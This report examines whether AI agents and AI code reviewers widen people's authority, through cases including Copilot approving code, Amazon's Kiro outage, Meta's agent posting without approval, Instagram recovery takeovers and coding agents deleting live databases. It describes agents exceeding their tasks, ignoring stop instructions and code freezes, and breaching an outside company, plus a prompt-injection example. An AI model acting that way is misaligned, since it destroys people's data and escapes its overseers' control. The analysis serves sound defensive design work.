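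Removing the click doesn't give requesters much new authority, since only people with write access can set Copilot to work and they could have run similar code themselves. But it does allow code to have effects before anyone has read it. A workflow with the web server's password can affect the live site before a merge, so a company that requires two people for a merge may wrongly think it has covered every change that matters. This gap existed for human programmers too, but they had usually written the code they were running.

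### When Copilot's own review counts

Copilot can also review code. In August 2025, GitHub stated that Copilot always left a comment and never an approval, so its reviews didn't count towards the required number of approvals. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can enable it for a whole organisation or for single repositories, and limit it to certain files. If someone adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

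GitHub's pages indicate that Copilot's approval may count for a change that Copilot wrote, although GitHub doesn't say so outright. GitHub writes in its documentation that the approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", and gives no exception for Copilot's own code. Five days before the announcement, GitHub (2026) had also extended full reviews to pull requests opened by its coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent.

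GitHub's rule against its coding agent approving pull requests doesn't necessarily apply to the reviewer, which is a separate feature with its own account name. The rule appears in a copy of GitHub's security documentation from April 2026, which states that the coding agent "cannot approve or merge a pull request". GitHub was describing the agent that writes code, several months before the reviewer could approve anything. A ban on authors approving their own work wouldn't necessarily apply to the reviewer either.

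Cursor's position is clearer. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a post on Cursor's forum, Reid_Greer complained that the company's approval agent was refusing to approve changes written by its coding agent. Cursor's staff treated this as a fault, changed the product, and asked whether clean pull requests from the coding agent were now being approved automatically.

If Copilot's approval does count for its own code, each repository that enables it needs one person fewer. The requester's approval still doesn't count.

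| Approvals required | Other people needed if Copilot's approval doesn't count | Other people needed if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

If only one approval is required, an employee could ask for a change, have Copilot write and approve it, and then merge it. GitHub doesn't let Copilot merge pull requests, but the person who merges can be the one who asked for the change. If two approvals were required, a second person would again have to approve it.

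The number of people also falls when a programmer writes the code and Copilot approves it, but then a person has written the code and an AI system has checked it. When Copilot does both, perhaps nobody has read the code. The second review may also add little, because by default Copilot's reviewer already checks the coding agent's work along the way. According to GitHub, the agent tries to fix the problems found before it finishes the pull request. A later approval from the same reviewer is weaker evidence than one from somebody who has not seen the code before.

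Copilot's reviewer also takes its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, not from the approved version of the code. GitHub presents this as a convenience because people can test new review instructions before merging them. It also lets anyone who can write to the branch influence the reviewer, whereas someone who drafts payments normally can't influence the person who releases them. GitHub recommends requiring specific teams to approve any edits to Copilot's configuration files, and a company that lets Copilot approve changes has a strong reason to do this.

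Automated approval can still be legitimate. An administrator has to turn it on, and a company may reasonably decide that corrections to its help pages don't need a second person. That decision is an explicit grant, which can override the approver limit. It becomes a problem if the company still tells its auditors or customers that two people approve every change. Even someone who regards approval as only a review would have reason to question this reviewer's independence, and GitHub advises customers to use Copilot's reviews "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them".

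### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows AWS customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused the outage, but Amazon disputes this.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a newspaper report in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI tool, make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated the tool as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. A senior employee called this and another alleged AI-related outage "small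 but entirely foreseeable", and said that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervention.

Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same misconfigured role. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

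A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default and that users can configure which actions it may take. In this case, the spokesperson said, an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

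In both accounts, the permissions belonged to a person and were broad enough to allow the damaging change. The two sides disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Amazon is right that the role would have allowed the same deletion by hand, but that doesn't show that the engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. If the employees are right, Kiro made that choice. A misconfigured role can do no harm for years until a person or program uses a permission that the role should not have included.

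On this evidence, the outage was a case of an over-permissioned person, not authority amplification. The engineer could have caused the same effect without Kiro, so the action would have passed a check of the approver limit. It is also unclear whether anyone approved the particular action, because neither Amazon's statement nor the reported employee accounts establish whether the engineer clicked "yes" to a prompt or configured Kiro to proceed without one.

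Least privilege would have been more useful, because a narrower role would have stopped both the engineer and the tool. A two-person rule that the system enforced would also have been more useful. If Amazon's normal practice required a second approval but the role let one engineer proceed without it, the rule was only a custom. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to live systems without peer review.

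Amazon added such a rule afterwards. Its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review" for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This addresses the employees' complaint about the missing second approval, even though Amazon rejects their explanation of the outage. Amazon hasn't published a detailed account of the incident or any results for the new safeguard, so it is hard to know how often engineers worked without review before, or how the rule works now.

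In a later statement about separate outages in its online shop, Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates this statement to 11 March and regards both of Amazon's replies as defensive. The denial is compatible with the February statement if peer review applies to everyone who needs access to AWS's live systems, whether they use AI or not.

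The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a "peer" or whether the safeguard covers access by agents. If the peer must be another engineer with authority over the same system, the rule restores the separation that the employees described as normal. But if an AI reviewer qualifies, one engineer could again start a change, have a program approve it and put it into production without involving a colleague.

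## Public cases in which agents or approvals widened authority

Amazon and its employees disagree about Kiro's part in the outage, but both accounts make it fairly clear whose permissions allowed the damage. Companies and journalists seldom publish everything needed to tell whether an incident widened anyone's authority: who asked for the action, who approved it, whose credentials it ran under, and what each party could have done alone.

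### Wrong advice inside Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, a technology news outlet that saw Meta's internal incident report, the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The answer contained errors. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that company and user data were exposed for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

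The post and the later change involved different people and different permissions.

| | The forum post | The change that exposed data |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | An engineer, for an analysis but not a post | Nobody asked the agent for it; an employee followed its advice |
| Who approved | Nobody | Not public |
| Whose credentials ran it | Not public | Apparently the employee's own |
| What each could have done alone | The engineer could presumably have posted the same answer | The employee could have made the same change |

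A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said that a footer notice identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. Meta also said that "no user data was mishandled", and a source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

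Meta's defence is right about permissions, because the employee who took the agent's bad advice could already make the change. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, made a similar point in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, saying that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach". The change gave more access to other engineers, who had neither asked for it nor approved it.

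But the defence omits the agent's unapproved post and doesn't explain why one employee's change could expose so much. Meta's internal report mentioned other issues that contributed to the breach, but what has become public doesn't identify them. If the change should have required a second person's approval, the employee had too much permission, as the engineer in the Kiro outage did. ITPro reports that the incident prompted a security review. Meta's statements to the press don't mention any change to the agent or to employees' access.

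### Account recovery on Instagram

A much larger incident that spring harmed Meta's customers. In a March 2026 update to *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta announced an AI support assistant that could carry out some requests itself, including password resets. The company had also started offering the assistant to some people who couldn't log in.

A locked-out owner can't prove who they are by logging in, so an account recovery system needs more power over the account than the person asking has shown a right to. It therefore needs another way to confirm that this person owns the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that for some requests Meta's system didn't properly check that the email address supplied matched the one on the account. The system sent password reset links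 to addresses that had no connection with the owner.

| | Instagram account recovery |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Outsiders, for accounts they didn't own |
| Who approved | Nobody; the system didn't ask the owners |
| Whose credentials ran it | The recovery system's own |
| What each could have done alone | The outsiders could not reset the owners' passwords; the system could |

An outsider who reset a password could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. According to SecurityWeek, the hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. The takeovers began around 17 April, according to Maine's official listing, cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and went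 on for about six weeks before Meta discovered them on 31 May.

Meta put the number of potentially affected people at 20,225. It describes this as an upper bound because the real owners may have accessed some of those accounts, though the newsletter *this week in security* reports it as "at least 20,225". The count covers only people without two-factor authentication whose accounts an intruder had probably entered, so it doesn't include every reset link that went to the wrong person.

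Meta says the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. That is plausible, and if it's true, making the language model more cautious would have been the wrong remedy, because the missing check belonged in ordinary software, at the point where the system decides whether to send the link.

This case met Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy, but Meta also failed to identify the requester. Checking the action against the requester's permissions would not have helped until Meta knew who the requester was, because the same request from the real owner would have been legitimate.

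When a company sends a reset link to the address on file, it is in effect asking the owner to approve the reset, because only someone who can read that mailbox can continue. Once an outsider could choose the address, they could both request the reset and approve it. Two-factor authentication still required the owner's approval, but only on accounts where the owner had switched it on.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links it had produced. It also required the affected users to prove their identity again and choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and said it was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Meta has given a fuller public account of its changes than the other organisations in these cases, probably because it was writing to state authorities.

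### ServiceNow's salary test

In 2025, the security team at ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, got one of the company's own agents to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) summarises an interview with Analytics India Magazine in which the company's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, described the test. ServiceNow had built the agent for routine HR requests, but the agent could also use a function that wrote to the pay database, and only its instructions kept it from doing so.

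| | ServiceNow's test |
|---|---|
| Who asked | ServiceNow's own security testers |
| Who approved | Nobody, as far as the published account goes |
| Whose credentials ran it | Not public |
| What each could have done alone | The agent could change salaries; whether the testers' accounts could is not public |

Whether the agent widened anyone's authority depends on the last two rows. In a post on ServiceNow's website, Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes a setting that determines whose permissions an agent uses. By default the agent inherits the permissions of the person who calls it, but a customer can have it run as a separate user. If the agent in the test inherited a tester's permissions, the tester must already have been able to change salaries, and nobody's authority grew. If it ran under its own account, a tester who couldn't change salaries may have gained that ability through the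 agent. Chen's post isn't about the test, and Cross doesn't say which setting the test used.

Cross's article is also inconsistent about the permissions. In its summary, the agent has "read access to salary records", but in the body it has access to a function that could write to them. The second version must be right, because an account that can only read a database can't change it.

Casey concluded that the permissions were at fault, not the model. Cross recommends giving each agent only the functions its job needs, so an agent that answers questions about leave could read only leave balances. He also recommends testing and formally approving changes to an agent's tools and instructions, and having high-stakes actions wait for a person's approval. Cross presents these as general guidance, and it's unclear which of them ServiceNow applied to this agent after the test.

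Making a person approve each salary change would be an improvement only if that person had authority over pay. If anyone on the HR team could click "approve", a colleague without that authority could release a pay rise, and ServiceNow would have replaced an over-permissioned agent with authority amplification.

### Coding agents that deleted live databases

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*).

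The agent had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, it encountered a mismatched credential, then used a broadly scoped token to send a single request to Railway, the company hosting the database.

| | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Who asked | PocketOS, for work on the staging environment |
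| Who approved | Nobody, by Crane's account |
| Whose credentials ran it | A token for PocketOS's account at Railway |
| What each could have done alone | Anyone with the token could delete the live database, and Crane presumably could too |

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Those instructions did not restrict what the token allowed. Railway received a valid credential and a request that the credential permitted.

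According to Tom's Hardware, Crane blamed the agent but also blamed Railway, because deleting the main database also wiped the backups. Early accounts described the data as lost, and Crane wrote that the company was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that Railway later confirmed it had restored the data. Restoring the data did not by itself limit what such a token can do.

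Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had run a destructive action "without being asked". This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of any event in its record. The UT Austin slides warn against relying on an agent's own report, and that warning applies to confessions as well as to claims of success.

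The approver limit would not have prevented the database's deletion. If the agent had asked Crane and he had clicked "yes" without reading, the check would have passed, because a founder can normally delete the company's own data. A prompt would at least have given him the chance to refuse. A token that worked only for the staging environment would have stopped the deletion even if he had approved it.

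A similar case came to light in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, which makes AI programming tools, had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin could presumably have deleted the data himself, but he had asked the agent for help with a software project and hadn't approved the deletion. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database.

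This also happens outside programming. Landymore recounts that Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, gave an agent control of her computer and wrote that it had nearly emptied her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Yue had every permission involved, but she was trying to withhold her approval.

Agents have also exceeded their tasks during safety and capability tests. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes a 2026 case in which a Meta model hacked another organisation. It was the third time in a few weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed an outside company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, also ran a test in 2026 in which an agent could do more than its testers intended.

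### Agents that run on their author's login

Microsoft has warned about an ordinary office arrangement in Copilot Studio, where colleagues share an agent that runs on the login of the person who built it. The warning does not involve any model misbehaving.

| | Copilot Studio agent on its maker's login |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Any colleague who can use the agent |
| Who approved | The maker set up the connection, but doesn't see each action |
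| Whose credentials ran it | The maker's |
| What each could have done alone | The maker could perform the action; the colleague may not be able to |

Microsoft has found this in practice, but it names no customer and describes no loss. New tools use the user's own credentials by default, which avoids the problem.

Someone who types an administrator password into a colleague's Windows prompt lends their authority to one program they can identify, while a maker who shares an agent that uses their login lends it to every future request, including those from people who join the company later. Some makers surely intend this. Letting all staff look up the holiday calendar through one login is harmless, and asking each person to sign in would be a nuisance. Sharing the login becomes a problem when it can also open the payroll.

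If the agent also asks its user to confirm each action, the result is authority amplification in the full sense. Suppose a director in the invented company builds a payment agent that uses the director's own login, and the analyst uses the agent. It asks the analyst to confirm a €30,000 payment. The analyst, who isn't able to release any payment directly, clicks "approve", and the payment is made in the director's name. The director may never learn of it, and the payment system's log will show a payment that the director was entitled to make.

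### Sorting the cases

A few cases fit more than one category, either because they involved two separate actions or because a missing fact would decide between them.

| What went wrong | Cases | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An approver released something they couldn't have done alone | No confirmed incident. Possible with Copilot Studio agents on their maker's login; TYPO3 found the gap in its own design | Thin: product documentation and one design record |
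| A requester reached past their permissions, with no approver | Instagram account recovery; Copilot Studio agents on their maker's login; possibly ServiceNow's test | Good for Instagram, where Meta described the fault to state authorities; general for Copilot Studio |
| A person had too many permissions | The Kiro outage; possibly the employee who made the change at Meta | Disputed for Amazon, incomplete for Meta |
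| An agent exceeded its task | PocketOS; Replit; Yue's inbox; the forum post at Meta; ServiceNow's test | Many cases, but mostly from the person affected or from second-hand reports |

Most public cases involve agents that exceeded their tasks. These cases make good stories, such as an agent deleting a company's database and then apologizing, and the victims have usually been free to tell them. The most thoroughly documented case is Instagram's, in which no employee had to approve anything.

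The first row is nearly empty, although it is the one the approver limit addresses. None of the incidents involved a named or described approver who approved an agent's action that they lacked permission to carry out themselves. The closest thing to direct evidence is the gap that TYPO3's developers found in their own design before it affected any built-in tool.

One explanation is that the failure is rare. Most agents in the news are coding agents, whose approvers can usually run the same commands by hand. Companies may have been slow to give agents work such as payments, where approvers have different limits. Finance and accounting made up a small share of the tool calls Anthropic studied.

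The other explanation is that it happens and nobody notices. When the manager approves the €30,000 invoice, the printing firm gets the money it is owed and nobody complains. An investigator would have to compare the payment with the manager's own limit, and reporters rarely get that kind of information even about incidents that do cause harm. Even the ServiceNow case can't be classified with certainty, because we don't know whether the testers could change salaries by hand.

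Both explanations are probably partly true. The empty row is therefore poor evidence that companies can ignore the problem, and no evidence that approvals are already widening authority on a large scale.

### What case reports can't show

Case reports can't show how often any of this happens. Calculating a rate from five incidents would require knowing how many agent actions could have gone wrong in the same way, and the reports don't include that total.

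In a SailPoint survey reported by ITPro, 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. The figures don't measure how often this happened at each company. They also don't distinguish systems that were off limits to the agent from those that were off limits to the person using it, so they can't show whether an agent exceeded its task or a person gained authority. SailPoint sells identity-security software and has a commercial interest in customers worrying about these risks.

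Meta reported the Instagram takeovers to state attorneys general, and journalists learned about the forum incident from internal documents. Crane and Lemkin posted about their own losses, and Casey chose to talk about a test that had harmed nobody. Events are more likely to become public in these ways if they are large, embarrassing or instructive. An honest payment above a manager's limit is none of those, so it could happen every week without being reported in the news.

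Several articles about one incident may all repeat the same source. Accounts of the PocketOS deletion, for example, rest mostly on Crane's post and Railway's reply. Details also change as outlets repeat them. The Information described Meta's agent as an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), from an incident monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of news stories, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". Landymore's article states as fact that Amazon's coding tool caused at least two AWS outages, which Amazon denies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* is more careful and describes the Meta case throughout as something that reporting "alleged". A trend measured by counting database entries partly reflects how much attention journalists paid to these incidents.

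Even in a well-documented case, it is unclear how much the agent contributed. The Meta employee might have found equally bad advice on a website. A human support worker might also have sent a reset link to the wrong address, but probably would not have done so thousands of times. Measuring the agent's effect would require comparing similar work with and without it, but an incident report covers only the occasion when something went wrong.

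The largest omission from the public cases is those that a control prevented. When TYPO3 refuses an approval, a colleague can deal with the run instead, and nobody posts about it. If one company's payment system had refused a thousand approvals above the approver's limit and another's had never received one, neither company would appear in the public record. GitHub's rule about who can approve Copilot's changes may have prevented a great many one-person merges, or hardly any.

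## How the three approaches compare in practice

The invented company's rules are simple and complete enough to test all three approaches on the €30,000 payment. We can't tell from published incidents which approach would have stopped it. The manager may release up to €10,000, and the agent's account may release up to €50,000. The manager has clicked "approve" on the analyst's request.

### The €30,000 payment under each approach

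Under least privilege, the company limits the agent's permissions to what the task needs. Here, a careful company would allow the agent's account to pay only the printing firm, and only €30,000. The payment system checks the request against the agent's permissions and pays. This result depends on the company defining the task correctly, but even with a perfect definition, the manager can approve a payment that they couldn't make by hand.

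With capabilities, the agent starts without any reference that can release money, and the manager approves a payment by giving it one. The payment system checks what the reference allows. The manager's reference only covers payments up to €10,000, so the manager cannot give the agent one that covers this invoice, and the agent cannot pay it. This works only if the agent has no other way to release money, such as a forgotten service account.

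With a delegation chain, the outcome depends on which person the token identifies as its subject and whose limits the payment system looks up. If the subject is the manager and the system applies the lower of the manager's and the agent's limits, it refuses the payment. If the subject is the analyst, the system also refuses the payment, but it would refuse the manager's €8,000 payment too. If the system looks up only the agent's limit, it pays the €30,000 and records the payment accurately.

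A good control should refuse the manager's €30,000 approval without blocking the manager's €8,000 approval or a director's €30,000 approval.

| Approach | Whose permissions count | Manager approves €30,000 | Manager approves €8,000 | Director approves €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, set by the task | Agent's | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Capabilities, supplied by the approver | Approver's | Refused | Runs | Runs |
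| Delegation chain, approver as subject | Approver's and agent's | Refused | Runs | Runs |
| Delegation chain, analyst as subject | Analyst's and agent's | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Delegation chain, only the agent's limit applied | Agent's | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Two of the five arrangements get all three payments right. In both, the approver's own permissions reach the payment system.

### Adding a sub-agent

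Now the payment agent passes the job to a release agent, which has its own account with a €50,000 limit.

Least privilege gave the wrong answer with one agent. The company could have avoided that by capping the payment agent at €10,000, but the cap would also have stopped directors from exceeding that amount. With the sub-agent, this cap no longer works because the payment system applies the release agent's limit instead. The company would have to cap every agent that can reach the payment system.

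Capabilities still block the €30,000 payment, because the payment agent never received a reference for that amount and so can't pass one on. The exception is when the release agent already has a broad payment reference from the deployer.

In a delegation chain with the manager as subject, the payment system also refuses the payment if the release agent's token still identifies the manager. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, it can apply the manager's limit, though not the payment agent's. But the release agent may call the payment system with a credential that identifies only itself. Surapani and colleagues describe how the user's identity can get lost when the main agent summarises the task and the sub-agent gets only a partial description. The payment system can then apply only the release agent's €50,000 limit.

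### Where a check can sit

All of these results depend on an enforcement point that has access to the relevant facts and can still stop the payment. Surapani and colleagues identify at least six places to put one.

| Place | What a check there can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and values | The state of the account or file, and calls that take another route |
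| In the orchestrator, which plans steps and assigns sub-agents | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Calls made outside its own framework |
| Around the tool | The exact values | Earlier steps and the tool's hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of the service | The target, the operation and the token's contents | The task, and whether untrusted text influenced the request |
| In the operating system | Files, network connections and running programs | Whether a payment or email serves the user's purpose |
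| In the service | The resource and the operation | Often everyone except the credential's holder |

A check close to the model has more information about the task and the reason for a request than a check close to the resource, but it is easier to bypass.

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. Text planted in an invitation leads it to propose emailing salary information to an outsider. A check around the email tool can detect that the recipient is an outsider, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A gateway without information about what led to the call must either block all outside email or let this one through. An orchestrator that tracks where instructions came from can refuse this email without blocking others. If the call bypasses the orchestrator, only the email service is certain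 to have a chance to refuse it. The example is an illustration, not a test, but it supports their recommendation to combine several checks.

A check needs the exact action, the approver's identity and the approver's permissions to apply the approver limit. In the invented company, the runtime has the action and the identity of whoever clicked to approve it, while the payment system has the action and everyone's limits, so neither has enough information by itself.

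### Why the agent's credential isn't enough

Suppose the manager approves a €30,000 payment to the printing firm on Monday, and a director approves an identical one on Tuesday. If each request contains only the agent's credential, the payee and the sum, the payment system receives the same information both times.

Let D(c, a) be the system's decision on action a under credential c. The approver limit requires

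- D(c, a) = refuse on Monday, because a ∉ P(manager);
- D(c, a) = allow on Tuesday, because a ∈ P(director).

No rule can give both answers, because c and a haven't changed. The system could avoid amplification only by allowing actions that every possible approver may perform:

a ∈ P(x₁) ∩ P(x₂) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ).

If the possible approvers are a manager and a director, both would be held to the manager's limit of €10,000. The director could then no longer approve the larger amounts that their own limit allows.

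Either the payment system must receive the approver's identity, or the runtime must look up the approver's limit before sending the request. Auth0's zoo example passes on the identity by giving the agent a token issued for the coordinator. If the runtime only looks up the limit in the payment system, the payment system still relies on the runtime to have checked it. TYPO3 needs neither approach because the same software records the approver and checks the approver's permissions.

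The approver's name should also come from a login record, not from the model's text. In their checklist, Surapani and colleagues ask whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intent. They think most deployments don't yet have a satisfactory answer.

Researchers have found that on the agent platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the service an agent ultimately calls receives the agent's identity but no information about what the human delegated. A company that relies only on these platforms' access rules will have to supply the approver's identity some other way.

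Surapani and colleagues estimate that a database permission check takes microseconds, while deciding whether a call fits a task may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The extra check compares a sum with one person's recorded limit, so it should take closer to microseconds, although fetching that limit from another system would add some delay.

### Seven requirements for agent authorization

Surapani and colleagues also propose seven requirements and rate how well current mechanisms meet them. They chose their 89 primary sources from about 180 candidate works, mainly from 2023 to 2026. They left out vendor marketing but included many preprints. A rating of "none" means only that they found no suitable mechanism in those sources.

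Two raters independently assessed ten families of mechanisms against each requirement. They disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings and settled those by discussion. "Complete" means only that a mechanism does everything it is designed to do, which may be quite narrow.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a payment | Best rating | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Attribution | The company can trace it to a person | Substantial | Tracing across organisations |
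| R2: Explicit delegation | A record states the payee, sum and period | Substantial | A shared way to describe tasks |
| R3: Narrowing at each step | A sub-agent can't receive a higher limit than its caller passes on | Complete, for capabilities | A way for other organisations to verify it |
| R4: Limits on combined actions | The agent can't piece together confidential facts from records it may read separately | Partial | A limit based on the whole task |
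| R5: Time limits and revocation | Cancelling the task stops a pending payment | Substantial | Expiry that follows the task, not the clock |
| R6: Enforcement at run time | Software outside the model can stop it | Complete, for sandboxes | A standard place and method for the check |
| R7: Tamper-resistant records | The agent can't alter the log | Substantial | Matching logs across organisations |

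Sandboxes don't help with the payment, despite their "complete" rating, because they control access to the computer and can't distinguish an authorized payment from an unauthorized one. Agent tokens such as Prakash's AIP have the broadest coverage, with "substantial" ratings on five of the seven requirements. However, they are among the least tested mechanisms, with evidence that is only "conceptual to prototype".

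The rating of "none" for capabilities on time limits and revocation seems too harsh. Capabilities include macaroons, and Surapani and colleagues themselves write that an agent can add a time limit to a macaroon. OAuth is rated "substantial" largely for its token lifetimes, which offer similar protection.

The main gaps are enforcement at run time and limits on combined actions. Several research systems can stop a call before it runs, but no standard ensures that every agent framework sends every call through such a check. For limits on combined actions, there is no satisfactory mechanism yet. An assistant that is allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that no single source reveals. Existing systems can track which sources contributed to an answer but can't measure what the answer reveals.

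None of the seven requirements limits an agent's actions to those its approver is permitted to take. A company could trace the €30,000 payment to the manager, record the delegation explicitly and narrow it at each later step without checking whether the manager was entitled to approve the payment.

### Three configurations

Surapani and colleagues apply the requirements to three configurations. The first uses the Model Context Protocol with OAuth inside one organisation. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud service. The third is an illustrative workflow in which an agent in one organisation gives work to an agent in another. For the first two, they relied on published specifications and platform documentation and didn't audit any live deployment.

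| Requirement | Model Context Protocol with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrowing at each step | None | None | None |
| Limits on combined actions | None | None | None |
| Time limits and revocation | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement at run time | Substantial | Substantial | None |
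| Tamper-resistant records | Partial | Substantial | None |

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision includes a step-up flow, in which an agent starts with few scopes and asks for more when an operation needs them. This helps with least privilege, but it covers only the link between the client and the tool server. In Bedrock, one agent calls another under permissions granted to its role, so the second agent doesn't receive a narrower version of what the user delegated. Surapani and colleagues attribute the main failures in all three configurations to programs passing along a credential without a description of the task.

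The paper's "substantial" rating for attribution in Bedrock is generous. The paper defines attribution as tracing an action to a verified chain of principals, but notes that Bedrock's record omits the human. The protocol configuration has the same omission and is rated only "partial". For approvals, this is the most important omission, because the service can't apply a person's limits without knowing who that person is.

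They think the best arrangement available today combines the protocol's narrow scopes, Bedrock's verified identities and logs, and a separate check on each call. The company would still have to set up that check to compare the action with the approver's permissions.

For a small deployment with one agent and fixed tools, they put attribution, enforcement and records first and leave the other requirements for later. The €30,000 payment could happen with only one agent, so even a small company shouldn't postpone the approver limit.

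### What companies report about approvals and audits

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems.

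According to Lagonsin's *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (2026), the security company Illumio published the research, which covered ten markets. Lagonsin mentions no separate polling firm or sponsor. Illumio calls itself "the breach containment company" in its press release *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection, Exposing Critical Visibility Gaps* (2025), so it has a commercial interest in customers worrying about what agents can reach.

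The 70% figure can also mislead, because it would count a company that stopped asking for approval of one routine change but still required approval for every payment. Other surveys suggest that many companies remain cautious. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported on surveys of companies with autonomous agents by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The share that let automated tests alone clear some changes to live systems, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Some of that fall may reflect differences in who answered each time.

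Lagonsin reports that 26% of respondents to Illumio's survey were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. This is more worrying for the approver limit than the survey's more prominent results, because the limit depends on accurate records of what each approver may do. An agent that can edit those records could raise the manager's limit before the check takes place.

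25% of respondents chose explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls for AI. Others may also have such definitions, since respondents could choose only two controls.

A log of every action would reveal a payment like the €30,000 one only if it also showed who approved the payment and what that person could release at the time. Many companies seem to lack even more basic information. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Surapani and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human across all their environments. That figure probably comes from a 2025 survey with 285 responses, which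 the alliance says Strata paid for and helped design.

### Comparison of the three approaches

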